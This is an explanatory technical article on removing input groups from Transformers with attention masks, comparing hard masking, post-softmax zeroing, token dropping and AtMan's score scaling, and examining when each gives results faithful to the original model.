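# Switching Input Groups On and Off with Attention Masks in Transformers, and Whether the Results Are Faithful

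## How attention carries information, and what removing an input means

A Transformer is a neural network that treats its input as a list of pieces and uses an operation called attention to pass information between them. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. It now underlies chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, as well as many image classifiers and forecasting models. Because the pieces exchange information only through attention, a researcher can hide some of them from the rest of the network by changing numbers inside the attention step, without editing the input. Comparing the output with and without the hidden pieces gives a measure of what they contributed. Whether that measure describes the original model depends on what happens inside a Transformer and on what counts as removing a piece.

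### Tokens and layers

A Transformer takes its input as a set of tokens. In a language model, a token is a word or part of a word, and the 2017 English-German model had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. An image Transformer divides the picture into square patches and treats each patch as a token. In a forecasting model, a token can be a time step, such as one hour of electricity demand. An input group is a set of tokens or features switched on or off together, such as a sentence, a region of an image or the history of one variable.

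The model first turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding (512 numbers in the original base model). Attention by itself ignores token order, so the model adds a second vector to each embedding, the position encoding, which depends only on the token's position. Vaswani and colleagues built theirs from sine and cosine waves of different frequencies. They also tried encodings learned in training and got nearly identical results.

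The sum of the two vectors then passes through a stack of layers. The original model has six layers in each half, and Qwen3-8B, an open language model, has 36 in total. Each layer has two parts. The attention step updates each token's vector with information from other tokens. The feed-forward block then transforms each vector separately, using the same weights at every position. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function (the original model sets negative numbers to zero), and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

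The attention step and the feed-forward block each compute an update and add it to the vector they receive, rather than overwriting it. This is called a residual connection. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write the result as a running sum. Leaving aside some rescaling, a token's vector after any layer equals its embedding plus all the updates added so far. A token's content therefore stays available at its own position through every layer, and a later layer can use it even if an earlier one did not.

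A transformer computes its output from the vectors in its top layer. A language model computes the probabilities of the next token from the vector at the last position. Many classifiers add a special token to the input and use its final vector as a summary of the whole input.

### The attention step

For every token the model computes three further vectors, by multiplying the token's current vector by three learned matrices. These are the query q, the key k and the value v. Take one token that is about to receive an update. The model compares its query with the key of each token i it may draw on, and every comparison yields an attention score:

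aᵢ = q · kᵢ / √d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the dot product q · kᵢ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. The softmax function turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

αᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

The output of the step is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight:

o = Σᵢ αᵢ vᵢ

Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights share one denominator, so raising one token's score lowers the weights of the others even though their scores have not changed.

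Dividing by √d keeps the scores from growing too large. If the entries of q and k are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so at d = 64 its standard deviation is 8. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products make the softmax's gradients almost vanish, which slows learning.

A layer runs several copies of this computation in parallel, called heads, each with its own learned matrices. The original base Transformer had 8 heads per layer, and Qwen3-8B has 32. Each head produces one weighted average, so using several lets the layer gather different kinds of information from different places. The model joins the heads' outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more matrix to get the update.

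A model that generates text from left to right must not use later tokens, or it could copy the answer during training. A causal mask prevents this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. Hiding an input group uses the same method. The original Transformer had two stacks, an encoder for the input and a decoder for the output. The decoder's cross-attention takes its queries from the decoder and its keys and values from the encoder.

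### The only route between tokens

Attention is the only part of a standard transformer layer that mixes positions. *The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (2025), a mathematical study, also places all interaction between tokens in the attention layer and none in the feed-forward layer. In *Sightline*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a theorem and checked the proof by computer. They asked how much a small change at one token can alter a head's output at a later token. The earlier token can act through its value, which enters the weighted sum, or through its key, which shifts the weights. Both effects are proportional to the attention weight from the later token to the earlier one, so a small change cannot pass through that head if the weight is zero. Applying this argument across layers shows that a piece of the input has no effect on the output, to first order,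 unless a path of attention connects them. If a mask holds the weight at zero whatever the token contains, the same structure rules out an effect from changes of any size.

Masking attention can isolate a group of inputs because, in a standard transformer, only attention moves information between positions. The mask must also block indirect routes, since information can move from token 3 to token 5 in one layer and from token 5 to the output position in the next. In Qwen3-8B, Xu and colleagues found that the direct route carried a median of 71% of the effect of removing a piece of the prompt, which leaves a substantial share for indirect routes. Masking attention doesn't guarantee isolation in hybrid models, which replace some attention layers with state-space layers. Those layers also move information between positions, by carrying a running state along the sequence.

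The size of a nonzero weight proves much less. A head can give a token nearly all its weight and pass nothing on, because its matrices cancel the token's content or because another head subtracts the same amount. Conversely, Xu and colleagues constructed a head whose weight on a token was about two billionths, yet changing that token flipped the output. This is possible because the token's content sets its key, so new content can raise the weight. In their own data, every piece of a prompt that the output used had far larger weights, so their construction shows that a tiny weight doesn't prove a token is irrelevant, but it doesn't describe common behaviour.

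Vaswani and colleagues hoped that attention "could yield more interpretable models", but treating the weights as explanations is disputed. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, summarize critics' objections that the weights agree poorly with other measures of importance and that several explanations can fit one outcome. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers*, maintain that the weights carry useful information without directly determining the output. Intervening on attention means changing the scores, running the model again and recording how the output changes, which measures an effect instead of inferring it from the size of a weight.

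### Explaining by removal

The idea of running a model with and without part of its input is older than the Transformer. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 explanation methods that rely on it, which they call removal-based explanations. They trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in a single circumstance. Each method must specify how to remove features, which model behaviour to record (such as the probability of a class or the size of the error), and how to summarise the results as a score for each feature. The simplest version removes one group of features and subtracts the new output from the original. If a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.90 for a whole photograph and 0.55 with the snout removed, the snout's contribution is 0.35. Other versions, such as Shapley values, need more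 computation because they average over many combinations of groups.

Most models require a fixed set of features and produce no output when one is missing, so running a model "without" a feature needs a definition. Covert and colleagues therefore introduce a second function, which takes the input and a list of features to keep. It ignores the values of all other features and matches the model when the list is complete. A model has many such extensions, and they can disagree whenever a feature is removed, so the choice of extension affects the explanation.

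One common way to remove an input is to replace its value with a fixed baseline. *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers* (Hertel, Pütz and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can go wrong with a feature that marks public holidays. If the baseline is "not a holiday", removing the feature on an ordinary day changes nothing, so the feature gets no credit. Yet the paper's electricity forecasting model, SHAPformer, which needs no baseline, credited the same feature with raising the forecast on ordinary weekdays in December, apparently because the model had learned to associate that month with low demand. The zero credit is correct relative to the baseline, but it is no use to someone who wants to know whether the forecast depended on the day being ordinary. The day of the week has no natural baseline at all, because setting every day to the same value, such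 as Monday, describes a week that cannot occur.

Another option is to draw replacement values from other examples in the data and average the model's output over many draws. If the draws ignore how features depend on each other, they can produce unrealistic inputs. Hertel and colleagues give the examples of Monday midnight followed by Friday noon, and a winter day at 30 °C. Such inputs are out of distribution, meaning they are unlike anything in the training data, so training never shaped the model's response to them. Drawing the missing values to fit the remaining ones would avoid this. Covert and colleagues argue that this is the only approach consistent with the standard axioms of probability, but they concede that it is hard to compute.

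To remove part of an image, people usually paint over it. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out random patches in a photograph of a flatworm, and ResNet-50, a convolutional network (an older type of image model that has no tokens), classified the result as a crossword puzzle. The black squares, which resemble a crossword grid, had themselves affected the prediction, a distortion the researchers call missingness bias. When they instead dropped the patches' tokens from a vision Transformer, it still predicted "flatworm" or a reasonable alternative such as "sea slug", though this example changes both the network and the removal method.

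Words are easier to delete than pixels, but deletion moves every later word to a new position. Masking attention keeps the remaining tokens and their position encodings in place, and it requires no filler for the removed input. But masking alone doesn't teach a model to handle missing inputs. Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, used attention masks to withhold some of the 196 patches in an image, and they caution that a model's predictions from such partial inputs may not behave as desired. Hertel and colleagues make the stronger claim that, without masked training, their model could behave arbitrarily when a feature is absent.

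### Two meanings of faithfulness

Researchers use "faithful" for two different properties. One comes from *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, where Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. They distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that has little to do with the model's actual computation. People can't detect this by judging whether the explanation looks right, because they have no independent view of what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg also propose measuring faithfulness in degrees. Every explanation simplifies and will therefore fail on some input, so it is more useful to measure how closely it matches the model's reasoning for a given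 model, task or kind of input.

The other meaning comes from research on circuits, the parts of a network that together produce some behaviour. Here the test is to switch off everything outside the circuit and see whether the remainder still behaves like the whole. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this ratio:

faithfulness = average of [m(circuit) − m(nothing)] / average of [m(full model) − m(nothing)]

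Here m is some measure of the output, and "nothing" is the model with every component held at its average activation. If m averages 4 for the full model, 0 for nothing and 3 for the circuit, faithfulness is 0.75. Because the ratio compares averages, errors in opposite directions on different inputs can cancel, so a circuit can score 1 without matching the model on every input. The score also depends on how components are switched off, so defining removal is a problem inside the network as well as for inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports systematically lower values when activations from other inputs replace the averages, but the difference was statistically significant only when the researchers switched off whole components, not when they cut the connections between them.

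For masked inputs, the first meaning concerns the explanation, and the second concerns whether a model with part of its input hidden still works the way the original does. Meeting one standard does not guarantee meeting the other. The difference between the outputs of the two runs is exactly the change the mask caused, but if the masked run is out of distribution, some of that change is a response to the gap and is wrongly attributed to the hidden group. Retraining a copy of the model on masked inputs can correct this response, but the explanation then describes the copy, which may weigh the same inputs differently from the original.

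## Masking a group completely

Hard masking hides an input group the same way a causal mask hides future tokens. It sets the attention scores for the group's tokens to minus infinity, so they receive no attention weight and the remaining tokens share all of it. In a standard Transformer, doing this in every layer has the same effect as deleting the group's tokens while keeping the others at their original positions.

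Transformer software already relies on this operation to handle padding, the dummy tokens that programs add to shorter inputs so that all inputs in a batch have the same length. *ADAPT* (2025), a paper on modelling the forces between atoms, explains that masking the padding keeps it from affecting the real tokens, whatever numbers it contains. An explanation method masks real tokens in the same way.

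### Before or after the softmax

Take again the three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and suppose the first belongs to the group to be hidden. To keep the arithmetic short, let the tokens' values be the single numbers 10, 4 and 2.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Sum | Attention output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1 | 7.81 |
| Token 1 masked before the softmax | 0 | 0.731 | 0.269 | 1 | 3.46 |
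| Token 1 zeroed after the softmax | 0 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.335 | 1.16 |

Masking before the softmax keeps the output a weighted average of the visible values, so it lies between 2 and 4. Zeroing the hidden token's weight after the softmax leaves weights that sum to 0.335, so the output shrinks to about a third of that average. Dividing by 0.335 turns the last row into the one above it. *Scaling Graph Reasoning in Language Models with Learnable Graph Positional Encodings* (2026) derives the general rule that the two masks are equivalent up to this normalisation factor. The more attention the hidden token had, the more the output shrinks.

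Zeroing after the softmax also does not hide the token completely. Its score still counts in the softmax denominator, so its content still affects the other tokens' weights. If the first token's score had been 0 instead of 2, the other two would have kept weights of 0.576 and 0.212. The mistake is easy to make because, as Covert and colleagues note, many image Transformers zero randomly chosen attention weights after the softmax during training, a technique called dropout.

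The two methods also measure different things. Let α be the hidden token's original weight, v its value and v̄ the average of the visible values under the renormalised weights. The original output is αv + (1 − α)v̄. The immediate changes are:

zeroing after the softmax: −αv

masking before the softmax: α(v̄ − v)

Masking therefore measures how much the hidden token differs from the rest. Masking a token whose value equals the average of the others has no immediate effect, although zeroing the token would still shrink the output.

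In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared zeroing with masking on a robot-control model. They applied both to the marker that opens the model's input, which attracts a lot of attention although its value is small. For zeroing, they set that value to zero and kept the attention weights, which gives the same output as zeroing the marker's weight after the softmax. On average, zeroing changed the attention output by 2.96 and masking by 5.67. The formulas suggest that masking had the larger effect because it changes the output by α(v̄ − v), which can be large even when v is small, whereas zeroing removes only αv.

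The robot's final actions showed the opposite pattern, changing by 0.235 under zeroing and only 0.039 under masking. Zeroing also raised the number of successful episodes from 107 to 140 out of 250, while masking made no statistically clear difference. Zheng and colleagues could not explain how the changes travel through the later layers. Someone who tried only one of the two edits could conclude that the marker matters a good deal or hardly at all, depending on which one they chose.

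### Why a mask in every layer amounts to deletion

We can compare two runs of the model on tokens divided into a visible set V and a masked set M. The masked run processes all the tokens, but in every layer and every head sets the attention score to minus infinity wherever a token in V would attend to a token in M. The deleted run processes only the tokens in V, each with the position it had in the full input. Induction over the layers shows that each token in V has the same vector in both runs after every layer.

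Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on its own content and position. Both are the same in the two runs, so the vector is too.

Now assume that the vectors in V agree after some layer. In the next layer, the model computes each token's query, key and value from that token's own vector, so these agree for all of V, and so do the scores between tokens in V. For a query in V, the masked run has an extra term in the softmax denominator for each token in M, but each of these terms is exp(−∞) = 0. The extra terms in the weighted sum of values also have zero weight, so the attention output is the same in both runs. The residual connection, the normalisation and the feed-forward block process each token separately, so the vectors in V still agree at the end of the layer.

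The agreement holds at the input and carries over from each layer to the next, so it also holds at the final layer. Any output the model computes from a visible token is therefore the same in both runs. Covert and colleagues state this result for image classifiers that predict from a summary token called the class token.

The argument doesn't depend on the model's weights or on how it was trained. It also holds for rotary position encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, because the visible tokens keep their positions. The masked tokens can still attend to the visible tokens in every layer, since no token in V attends to them. *Moonstone* (2026), which presents a model for images of the Moon, masks tokens this way. Where an instrument has no data, the model inserts placeholder tokens and masks them only as keys. The model still computes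 outputs for the placeholders, but the program discards them.

The mask must stop every visible token from attending to the group, not just the token that produces the output. Otherwise, information from the group can still reach the output indirectly through other tokens. Researchers sometimes leave these indirect routes open on purpose, to test a single connection.

*Masked Attention Pooling Is Invariant to Padding and Permutation* (Sadek and Yilmaz, 2026) proves a related result for one layer in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each proof step. The theorem concerns attention pooling, a softmax-weighted average that combines many vectors into one. Adding any number of masked rows, with any real numbers in them, leaves the average unchanged. The theorem does not cover layers that mix the rows before pooling, so the induction is needed for those.

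These statements assume exact arithmetic. Much software uses a large negative number such as −10⁹ in place of minus infinity. In 32-bit arithmetic this usually makes no difference, because exp(−10⁹) rounds to zero. *SAFE-DiT* (2026) notes that even mathematically interchangeable masks can give results that differ in the last digits, because the order in which a processor adds numbers affects rounding. Such differences are normally negligible, but they can grow when each output affects the next input. Zheng and colleagues ran the same unmodified robot policy twice with the same random seeds, and 7 to 11% of episodes succeeded in one run but failed in the other. Small effects of a mask are therefore best judged against the variation between repeated unmasked runs.

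Although the masked run is equivalent to running the model on the shortened input, the model may not handle that input well, and accuracy can suffer when much of the input is hidden. The gap also remains detectable from the positions of the visible tokens. When Covert and colleagues retrained a classifier on images with the important patches removed, its accuracy apparently benefited from the locations of the missing patches. This advantage disappeared when they retrained it without position encodings.

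### Where the equivalence breaks

The proof holds only if the mask is applied from the first layer. If it starts later, the visible tokens already contain some of the hidden content, and blocking attention from then on doesn't remove it. Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera (2024), in *Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions*, tested the consequences on a small vision Transformer. Their method starts with every patch of an image hidden, then repeatedly reveals the patch that most raises the model's confidence in the correct class. The resulting order of importance accounts for overlap between patches, because a patch that shows the same thing as an earlier one adds little and so comes late.

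For the layer experiment, they added a large negative number to the hidden patches' scores from a chosen layer through the last, and computed a separate patch order for each starting layer. They then revealed each image's patches in that order and recorded the model's accuracy. The images were 1,000 photographs, one from each class, that the model classified correctly when complete. Masks that began in earlier layers produced orders with better accuracy curves, meaning that these orders placed informative patches earlier.

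This result fits the proof, but the test favours early masks. When Sumiyasu and colleagues measured accuracy, they always deleted the unrevealed patches at the input, whichever layer the mask had started from. Masking from the first layer is equivalent to that deletion, so an order computed this way was chosen under the same conditions later used to score it. A late mask instead measures how much the remaining layers still depend on reading from a patch after the early layers have spread its content to other positions. The experiment shows that late masks are a poor substitute for deletion, at least in this model, but not that they measure this remaining dependence incorrectly.

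The output step can also undo the mask. Some image classifiers have no summary token and instead average the final vectors of all patches. Residual connections keep each hidden patch's content at its own position, so the average includes it. With 98 of 196 patches hidden, half of the averaged vectors come from hidden patches. Covert and colleagues recommend averaging over the visible tokens only. The sum must then be divided by 98, because replacing the hidden vectors with zeros and still dividing by 196 would halve the result.

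In other architectures, information can travel by routes that attention masks don't control. The Swin Transformer computes attention inside small windows of an image and, between stages, merges neighbouring patches into a single token. If one of the merged patches is hidden and another is visible, the new token contains information from both. Separately, if every patch in a window is hidden, the window's queries have nothing to attend to. Englebert, Stassin and colleagues therefore say in *Explaining through Transformer Input Sampling* that their token-dropping method is not directly applicable to such hierarchical models. Convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels or patches, cause similar leaks. A convolution with overlapping windows before the first layer copies parts of a hidden region into neighbouring tokens before any attention mask can act.

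A mask also can't hide part of a token. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 numbers, and the model turns all of them into one vector. Masking that token hides the whole patch, even if it contains both the edge of an object and some background. In a forecasting model, one hour's token may combine the temperature, the day of the week and past electricity demand. Hiding only the temperature requires masking that feature before the model combines it with the others. In text, by contrast, a long word may span several tokens, and hiding it requires masking all of them.

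In language models, it also matters when the mask is applied. These models generate an answer one token at a time and cache the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. As *InfoFlow KV* (2026) describes, the model usually processes the whole prompt first, stores its keys and values at every layer, and then uses them to generate the answer. In later layers, those keys and values already contain information from other tokens. *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) notes that a stored key-value pair can contribute to every later step of generation.

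A prompt might consist of a medical note followed by a question. If the program masks the note only when the answer begins, the stored keys and values for the question still carry information from the note, so the program has to recompute them with the mask in place. Tokens before the note need no recomputation because the causal mask already prevented them from attending to it.

Answer tokens generated before the mask is applied can also leak the hidden information. If a model wrote "because of the peanut allergy" while it could see the note, it can keep giving suitable advice after the note is hidden, because the fact is now in its own answer. Regenerating the whole answer with the mask in place avoids this. If the researcher instead compares the probability of a fixed answer with and without the note, hiding the note may make the first mention of the allergy much less likely but change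 later mentions little, because they can draw on the first. The measured contribution then falls mainly on the first mention, even if the whole answer depends on the note.

### When every token is masked

If all the scores for a query are minus infinity, every term in the softmax denominator is zero and each weight becomes 0/0. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) observes that this never happens in the ordinary operations it describes, because every query can attend to at least one position. It can happen when computing an explanation, where a natural baseline is the coalition with every input group switched off.

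The usual remedy is to leave at least one token out of the groups so that it always stays visible. An image classifier can still make a prediction with all 196 patches masked, because its class token attends to itself. In a language model, the question or the start-of-text token can stay visible. The output from these remaining tokens is the baseline against which each group's contribution is measured.

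In the undefined case, software that masks with true minus infinity returns "not a number", an error value that spreads through later calculations. Using a large negative number instead produces an error that is harder to notice. Sadek and Yilmaz masked two rows containing (1, 2) and (3, 4) by setting both scores to −10⁹. Because the scores were equal, the softmax gave the rows equal weight, and the program returned (2, 3), the average of the content the mask was supposed to hide.

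If code adds a negative constant to the scores instead of replacing them, masking every row can reproduce the unmasked weights, because adding the same finite number to every score leaves the softmax unchanged. A constant as large as −10⁹ usually prevents this in 32-bit arithmetic, but only because rounding removes the small differences between the scores, which again makes the weights equal. Sadek and Yilmaz avoid both errors by defining the output as zero when no row is visible. In a Transformer layer, the attention step would then add nothing, or only a constant, to the token's vector.

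### Other ways of removing tokens

Besides hard masking, there are several other ways to remove a group of tokens. They differ in how they affect the positions of the remaining tokens and in what replaces the group.

| Method | Positions of the other tokens | What they can read in the group's place |
|---|---|---|
| Hard masking in every layer | Unchanged | Nothing |
| Dropping tokens before the first layer | Unchanged | Nothing |
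| Zeroed embeddings | Unchanged | A zero vector, which fills up in later layers |
| Mask token | Unchanged | A vector that stands for a gap |
| Deleting text | Later tokens move forward | Nothing, but the text at the cut may form different tokens |

By the proof above, dropping tokens and hard masking give the same output if the program adds the position encodings before dropping any tokens, so the choice between them is practical. Hard masking keeps every input the same length, so one batch can contain coalitions of different sizes, which is why Covert and colleagues preferred it. Dropping tokens saves computation. With half the tokens, each attention step compares about a quarter as many pairs.

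Englebert and colleagues use that saving in Transformer Input Sampling. The method first runs the model on the complete image and collects the patches' internal vectors from every layer. A clustering algorithm then condenses these vectors into 1,024 patterns, each assigning a number to every patch. For each pattern, the method keeps the 98 patches with the highest numbers, drops the other 98, and records the probability of the class in question. A patch's final score is the average probability over all the runs that included it. A patch can therefore score well just by appearing alongside informative ones, so the score doesn't measure the effect of adding the patch to a fixed set. The researchers report good results with as few as 128 patterns.

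In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025) remove one patch at a time. The influence of a patch is the model's confidence in the correct class with all 196 patches minus its confidence with the other 195. They use these scores to find images where the model relies on something outside the labelled object, such as a watermark. They argue that removing the token, instead of painting over it with black, grey or blur, keeps the input within the model's natural input space. For a model trained only on complete images, this is plausible when one patch is missing but less so as more are removed.

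Zeroing a token's embedding does not remove the token from a standard attention step. If the model adds no constant terms, a zero vector has a zero key and so a score of 0, which adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator. In the earlier example, zeroing the first token changes the scores to 0, 1 and 0 and the weights to 0.212, 0.576 and 0.212. The attention output is 2.73, compared with 3.46 under hard masking. When the real tokens have negative scores, the zeroed token receives more attention than any of them. Sadek and Yilmaz show how the error grows with the number of zeroed rows. Two rows with values of 2 and 6 and scores of 0 should average to 4, but with p zeroed rows left in the softmax the result is 8/(2 + p), which is only 2 when p = 2.

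The zeroed token also doesn't stay empty, because attention in the first layer adds information from other tokens to it, and later layers can pass that information on. If the program adds the position encoding after the zeroing, the token isn't empty even at the start. *From Attention Masks to Inert Zero-Vector Tokens* (2026) notes that inserting a zero vector in standard attention isn't equivalent to leaving the token out, and proposes a modified form of attention in which it would be.

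Models such as BERT are trained with a mask token, a special embedding that stands for a missing word, so replacing a word with it gives the model a familiar input. In a model trained without a mask token, the embedding is as unfamiliar as any other new vector. Even in a model trained with one, the token still takes a share of the attention and indicates that something belongs in that position.

Deleting text shifts everything after it and can also change the tokens. Many tokenisers, the programs that split text into tokens, include the preceding space in a word's token, so removing the first sentence of a prompt can change the first token of the second. In a conversation, later replies also lose access to the deleted message. Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, therefore use masks to measure how much one speaker's messages help to predict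 another's next message. The runs with and without the mask then contain the same tokens in the same positions.

For a different task, they found that masking and deletion gave opposite answers. They took 325 claims from student essays, each with two supporting premises, and measured how much each premise alone and both together helped a language model, LLaMA 3.2-3B, predict the claim, compared with a run with neither. With deletion, the average gains were 0.84 and 0.82 bits per token for the single premises and 1.34 for the pair. With masking, they were 6.68, 6.51 and 6.74. They also calculated synergy, the information available only from the two premises in combination. It averaged +0.32 under deletion and −0.09 under masking, and its sign differed between the two methods in 59% of cases.

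Goodall and colleagues attribute the inflation to positions, because the hidden premises still push the claim further along the sequence. The proof supports part of this account, since it shows that masking and deletion can differ only through positions or tokenisation if the mask is complete. But LLaMA uses rotary encodings, in which attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. When both premises are hidden, shifting the whole claim does not change the distances between its tokens.

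The three increases may also be similar in size because all three are measured against the run with neither premise. If that run went wrong for some other reason, such as the mask also hiding the marker that opens the text, every gain would rise by the same amount. The published comparison doesn't separate these explanations. Running the claim alone at the start of the sequence and at its later position, with the opening marker visible and then hidden in each case, would show which of the two is responsible.

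## Turning a group down by scaling its attention scores

Hard masking reduces a token's attention weight to zero. Score scaling instead changes the token's attention scores by a finite factor, so other tokens still attend to it, but to a different degree. The main example is AtMan, short for attention manipulation, which Deiseroth, Deb and colleagues (2023) presented in *ATMAN* as a way to explain large generative models with hardly more memory than it takes to run them. Several of them worked at Aleph Alpha, a German AI company that built the method into its products.

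### How AtMan scores a token

AtMan measures how much less likely a given continuation, the target, becomes when one input token is turned down. It uses cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the target, averaged over the target's tokens if there are several. The procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on the unmodified prompt and record the cross-entropy of the target.
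2. Pick a token i. In every head of every layer, multiply the scores that queries give to token i by 1 − f. Deiseroth and colleagues use f = 0.9, which leaves a tenth of each score.
3. Apply the softmax as usual, finish the run and record the new cross-entropy.
4. Subtract the first value from the second. The difference is the token's relevance. Restore the scores and move on to the next token.

In symbols, with aᵢ for an attention score and L for the cross-entropy of the target:

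new score = (1 − f) aᵢ

relevance of token i = L(token i suppressed) − L(unmodified)

In the paper's example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and" and the target is "fries". The unmodified model gives a cross-entropy of 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of about 18%. Suppressing "burgers" produces the highest value of any token, 14.2. Whether that is the new cross-entropy or the increase in it, the probability of "fries" drops below one in a million. Testing every token in a prompt of n tokens takes n runs in addition to the unmodified one.

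Deiseroth and colleagues derive this score from influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one example were missing from its training data. They treat the run with scaled attention as an approximation to the model trained without that example. The analogy is loose, since scaling attention removes nothing from training. The score can be interpreted without the analogy, as the measured effect of an edit, but this requires knowing what the edit does to the attention weights.

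### What the multiplication does to the weights

Deiseroth and colleagues call the edit "suppression" when f is between 0 and 1, but the name fits only if the score is positive. The table shows the first token's weight in three sets of scores, before and after editing only that token's score. The last column shows its weight after adding log(0.1), about −2.3, to the score instead.

| Scores | Original weight | Score multiplied by 0.1 | log(0.1) added to score |
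|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665 | 0.247 | 0.166 |
| −2, 1, 0 | 0.035 | 0.180 | 0.004 |
| −1, −2, −3 | 0.665 | 0.830 | 0.166 |

In the first row, multiplication lowers the score from 2 to 0.2, and the weight falls as intended. In the second, it raises the score from −2 to −0.2, which gives the token five times its original weight. Scores can be negative because they are computed from dot products. Amplification has the same problem, because AtMan amplifies with a negative f, which makes a positive score larger but a negative one more negative.

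The size of the effect also varies with the score. If a token's odds are its weight divided by the combined weight of the other tokens, then multiplying its score aᵢ by 1 − f multiplies its odds by exp(−f aᵢ). At f = 0.9, the odds fall about sixfold for a score of 2, about 8,000-fold for a score of 10, and not at all for a score of 0. The same f can therefore nearly remove a token in one head and amplify it in another where its score is negative.

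The third row shows why this matters. The softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so −1, −2, −3 gives exactly the same weights as 2, 1, 0. Yet multiplying the first token's score lowers its weight in one case and raises it in the other. Adding the same fixed vector to every key in a head shifts all the scores for a given query by the same amount, which leaves the attention weights and the model's output unchanged for every input. AtMan's relevance scores can still change.

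Adding log c to the score avoids this problem. Since exp(aᵢ + log c) = c · exp(aᵢ), the token's odds change by a factor of c whatever its score was, so c = 0.1 cuts them tenfold. Setting c = 1 leaves the model unchanged, and the result approaches hard masking as c approaches zero, because the token's weight also approaches zero. Multiplying the score never reaches hard masking, because even f = 1 only sets the score to zero. In the first row, that leaves the token with a weight of 0.212, the same as zeroing its embedding did earlier.

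A tenfold cut can still be too weak, since it only lowers a token's weight from 0.99 to 0.91. If the cut barely changes the output, the model may not need the token, or it may still be attending to it. Repeating the run with a smaller c, or with a hard mask, would help distinguish these cases.

Aleph Alpha's software uses the additive version by default, adding the logarithm of a control factor, normally 0.1, to the scores, according to the documentation in Aleph Alpha's *Explanation*. It also offers a multiplicative option that first shifts the scores. The documentation prints the formula for this option with two minus signs in a row, but the shift is evidently meant to subtract the lowest score from every score so that none is negative. Scores of −2, 1 and 0 would become 0, 3 and 2, and suppressing the first token would leave its weight at 0.035. Suppression could then no longer raise a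 token's weight, though it still couldn't lower the weight of the lowest-scoring token. The equation in the 2023 paper has no such shift, so a programmer who follows it literally can amplify tokens while trying to suppress them.

### Suppressing similar tokens together

Turning down one token reveals little if other tokens carry the same information. The word "burgers" appears once in the prompt about Ben, but dozens of patches in a photograph of a panda may show black and white fur. The model can then still recognise the animal with any one of those patches suppressed, so scoring patches one at a time would make every patch look unimportant.

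AtMan's answer is to suppress a patch together with the patches that resemble it. It measures resemblance by cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths, which equals 1 when they point in the same direction. The method computes these similarities once, from the embeddings that enter the first layer, and uses them in all layers. If another token has similarity s of at least 0.7 to the chosen one, AtMan multiplies its scores by 1 − f·s. With f = 0.9, the factors are:

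| Similarity to the chosen token | Factor applied to the scores |
|---|---|
| 1 (the token itself) | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 |
| Below 0.7 | 1 (no change) |

The paper's main image experiments use MAGMA, a language model that accepts images as well as text. Its image tokens come from CLIP, a separate vision network trained to match images with text, and Deiseroth and colleagues rely on CLIP tending to give related content similar embeddings. In example photographs of a frog, a sheep, a fish and a polar bear, suppressing single patches picked out the animal only occasionally and often marked a patch at an edge, which they take as a sign that information collects there as the layers process the image. Suppressing similar patches together removed this effect in these images.

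Each score describes a group of patches, even though the picture displays it on one patch. A patch that the model did not use can score highly because similar patches are suppressed with it. For example, suppressing a patch of plain sky may also suppress half the image, and the patch may score highly for that reason alone. The groups also overlap, so the scores can't be added up to give the contribution of a region. Because CLIP has processed the whole image before AtMan intervenes, a token may already carry information from outside its own patch.

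In an appendix, Deiseroth and colleagues report that the additive edit slightly improved the results on images when they suppressed single tokens, but slightly worsened them when they suppressed similar tokens together. They found that it worked "more naturally in principle" but skewed the factors for the neighbouring tokens. For a score of 5, multiplication cuts the chosen token's odds to about 1% of their original value, and those of a neighbour with similarity 0.7 to about 4%. Adding the logarithms of the same factors leaves 10% and 37%, so the neighbour remains much easier for the model to read. The published search for good values of f and the similarity threshold used the multiplicative formula, so the additive one might do better with values tuned for it. Aleph Alpha's service leaves the grouping off unless the user sets a threshold.

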